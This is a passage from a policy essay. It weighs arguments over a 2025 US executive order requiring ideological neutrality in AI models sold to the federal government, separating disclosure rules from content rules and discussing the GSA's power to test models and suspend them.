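Critics argue that official neutrality rules replace the operator's ideology with the government's. The text of the 2025 order is good evidence for this. As Harper quotes it, models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order names no right-wing dogmas, but it does object to models that incorporate concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Informed people disagree about how much these concepts explain, so classing them as dogma takes a side on a contested question.

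The effects may also reach people who never deal with the government. Developers would rather not train separate models for federal agencies and everyone else, so a condition on federal sales can change the model the public uses. A developer that doesn't know what counts as "ideological" also has a reason to avoid whatever might annoy the current administration.

Defenders can reply that the government is a customer and may specify what it buys, so a ministry need not pay for a model that lectures its staff. Without such rules, the operator's ideology remains, and voters cannot remove the head of an AI company as they can a government. The guidance is also milder than the order's title suggests. Vought repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and agencies mostly have to collect documents. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025),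 by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the vendors' obligations as transparency, documentation and disclosure.

The reply works well for disclosure rules but badly for content rules. A requirement to hand over the system prompt and the results of paired political tests would be just as useful to an administration of the other party, and it doesn't dictate the model's conclusions. The GSA's power to test for "unsolicited ideological content" does concern content, and Will reports that the government can also test for "other factors" of its own choosing and suspend a model at any time. A Republican who is comfortable with that clause should consider how a Democratic administration might apply it to a model that questions affirmative action.
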